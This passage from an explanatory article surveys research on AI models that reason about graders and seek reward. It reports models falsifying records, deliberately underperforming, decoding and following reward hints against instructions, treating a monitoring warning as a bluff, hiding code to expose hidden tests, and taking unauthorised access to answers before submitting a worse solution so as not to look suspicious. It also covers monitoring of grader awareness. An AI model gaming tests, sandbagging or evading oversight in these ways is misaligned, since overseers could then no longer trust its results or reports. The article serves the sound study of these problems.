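The rate of falsified records also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%, while deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model stopped falsifying records for better reasons or just stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations.

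### Taking the bait

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) tests models when a user's request for a number conflicts with a hint about what earns reward. The late o3 snapshot followed the hint more often than the early snapshot or the released model. It increasingly did so when the label was "score" or "grade" instead of "reward", but not when the label was "cost" or "loss". This is evidence that the model responded to the label's meaning and didn't just follow any conspicuous hint.

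The model also worked to find out what earned reward. When the researchers wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late snapshot decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it. It sometimes followed the hint even after they told it that doing so would be misaligned and that they didn't want it. Warning it that people would read its reasoning didn't stop it completely, and in some cases it decided that the warning was a bluff.

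These results leave open whether the model values reward for itself or as a means to something else. In the comments on *A Toy Environment*, one reader argues that only a model that wants reward on the current task would take such obvious bait, since a model with a hidden long-term aim should avoid it for fear of retraining. One of the researchers replies that a model with such an aim could reasonably expect nobody to retrain it over a toy task, and that it might also have a general habit of going for reward because doing so had served its aim well in training.

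Truthfully offering a model a reward for bad behaviour should in principle separate these cases. But when a prompt mentioned reward, the o3 snapshots reasoned at great length about what the researchers might really want, and the researcher found that this reasoning could fit nearly any interpretation.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training may favour a single motive that applies to every task over a collection of habits, as Mallen argued. A simple calculation shows how this could depend on the number of tasks. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about the grader, s its success rate in those attempts, and h its success rate when it relies on habits. Its average reward is then

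ps + (1 − p)h

Suppose p is 1%, s is 60% and h is 40%. If each of these probabilities depends on its own adjustable score, through the two-option version of the softmax function, a small training step pushes the scores for p and h by amounts proportional to

p(1 − p)(s − h) = 0.002 and (1 − p)h(1 − h) = 0.238

On a single task, the push towards better habits is 120 times as strong as the push towards reasoning about the grader. Habits will probably come to work just as well before that reasoning becomes common, and the reasoning then loses its advantage.

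Suppose the model trains on many tasks. If reasoning about the grader carries over fully from each task to the others and habits don't carry over at all, the two pushes are equal at first with 120 tasks. If the model initially reasons about the grader in only 0.1% of attempts, it takes 1,200 tasks for them to be equal. That initial share depends partly on pretraining text, so frequency would affect how easily reward can produce a reward-seeker.

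The calculation simplifies real training, where some habits, such as careful arithmetic, are useful in many tasks, and thinking about the grader may not help much in any of them. The calculation explains why more varied training could favour reward-seeking, but we would need to measure these quantities in real models to predict when it does.

### Signs in later models

Several newer models have shown related behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a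 deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was clearly thinking about oversight, but it gave up part of its score, so it wasn't simply trying to get the highest reward on the task.

Anthropic also monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues point out that someone reading only the written reasoning would have missed those cases. But a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

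The system card for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, reports an experiment on whether the model's unspoken reasoning about graders, which had increased during training, affected its behaviour. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training environments, so thinking about the grader had helped it produce rewarded outputs. Most of the changes in its behaviour were in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.
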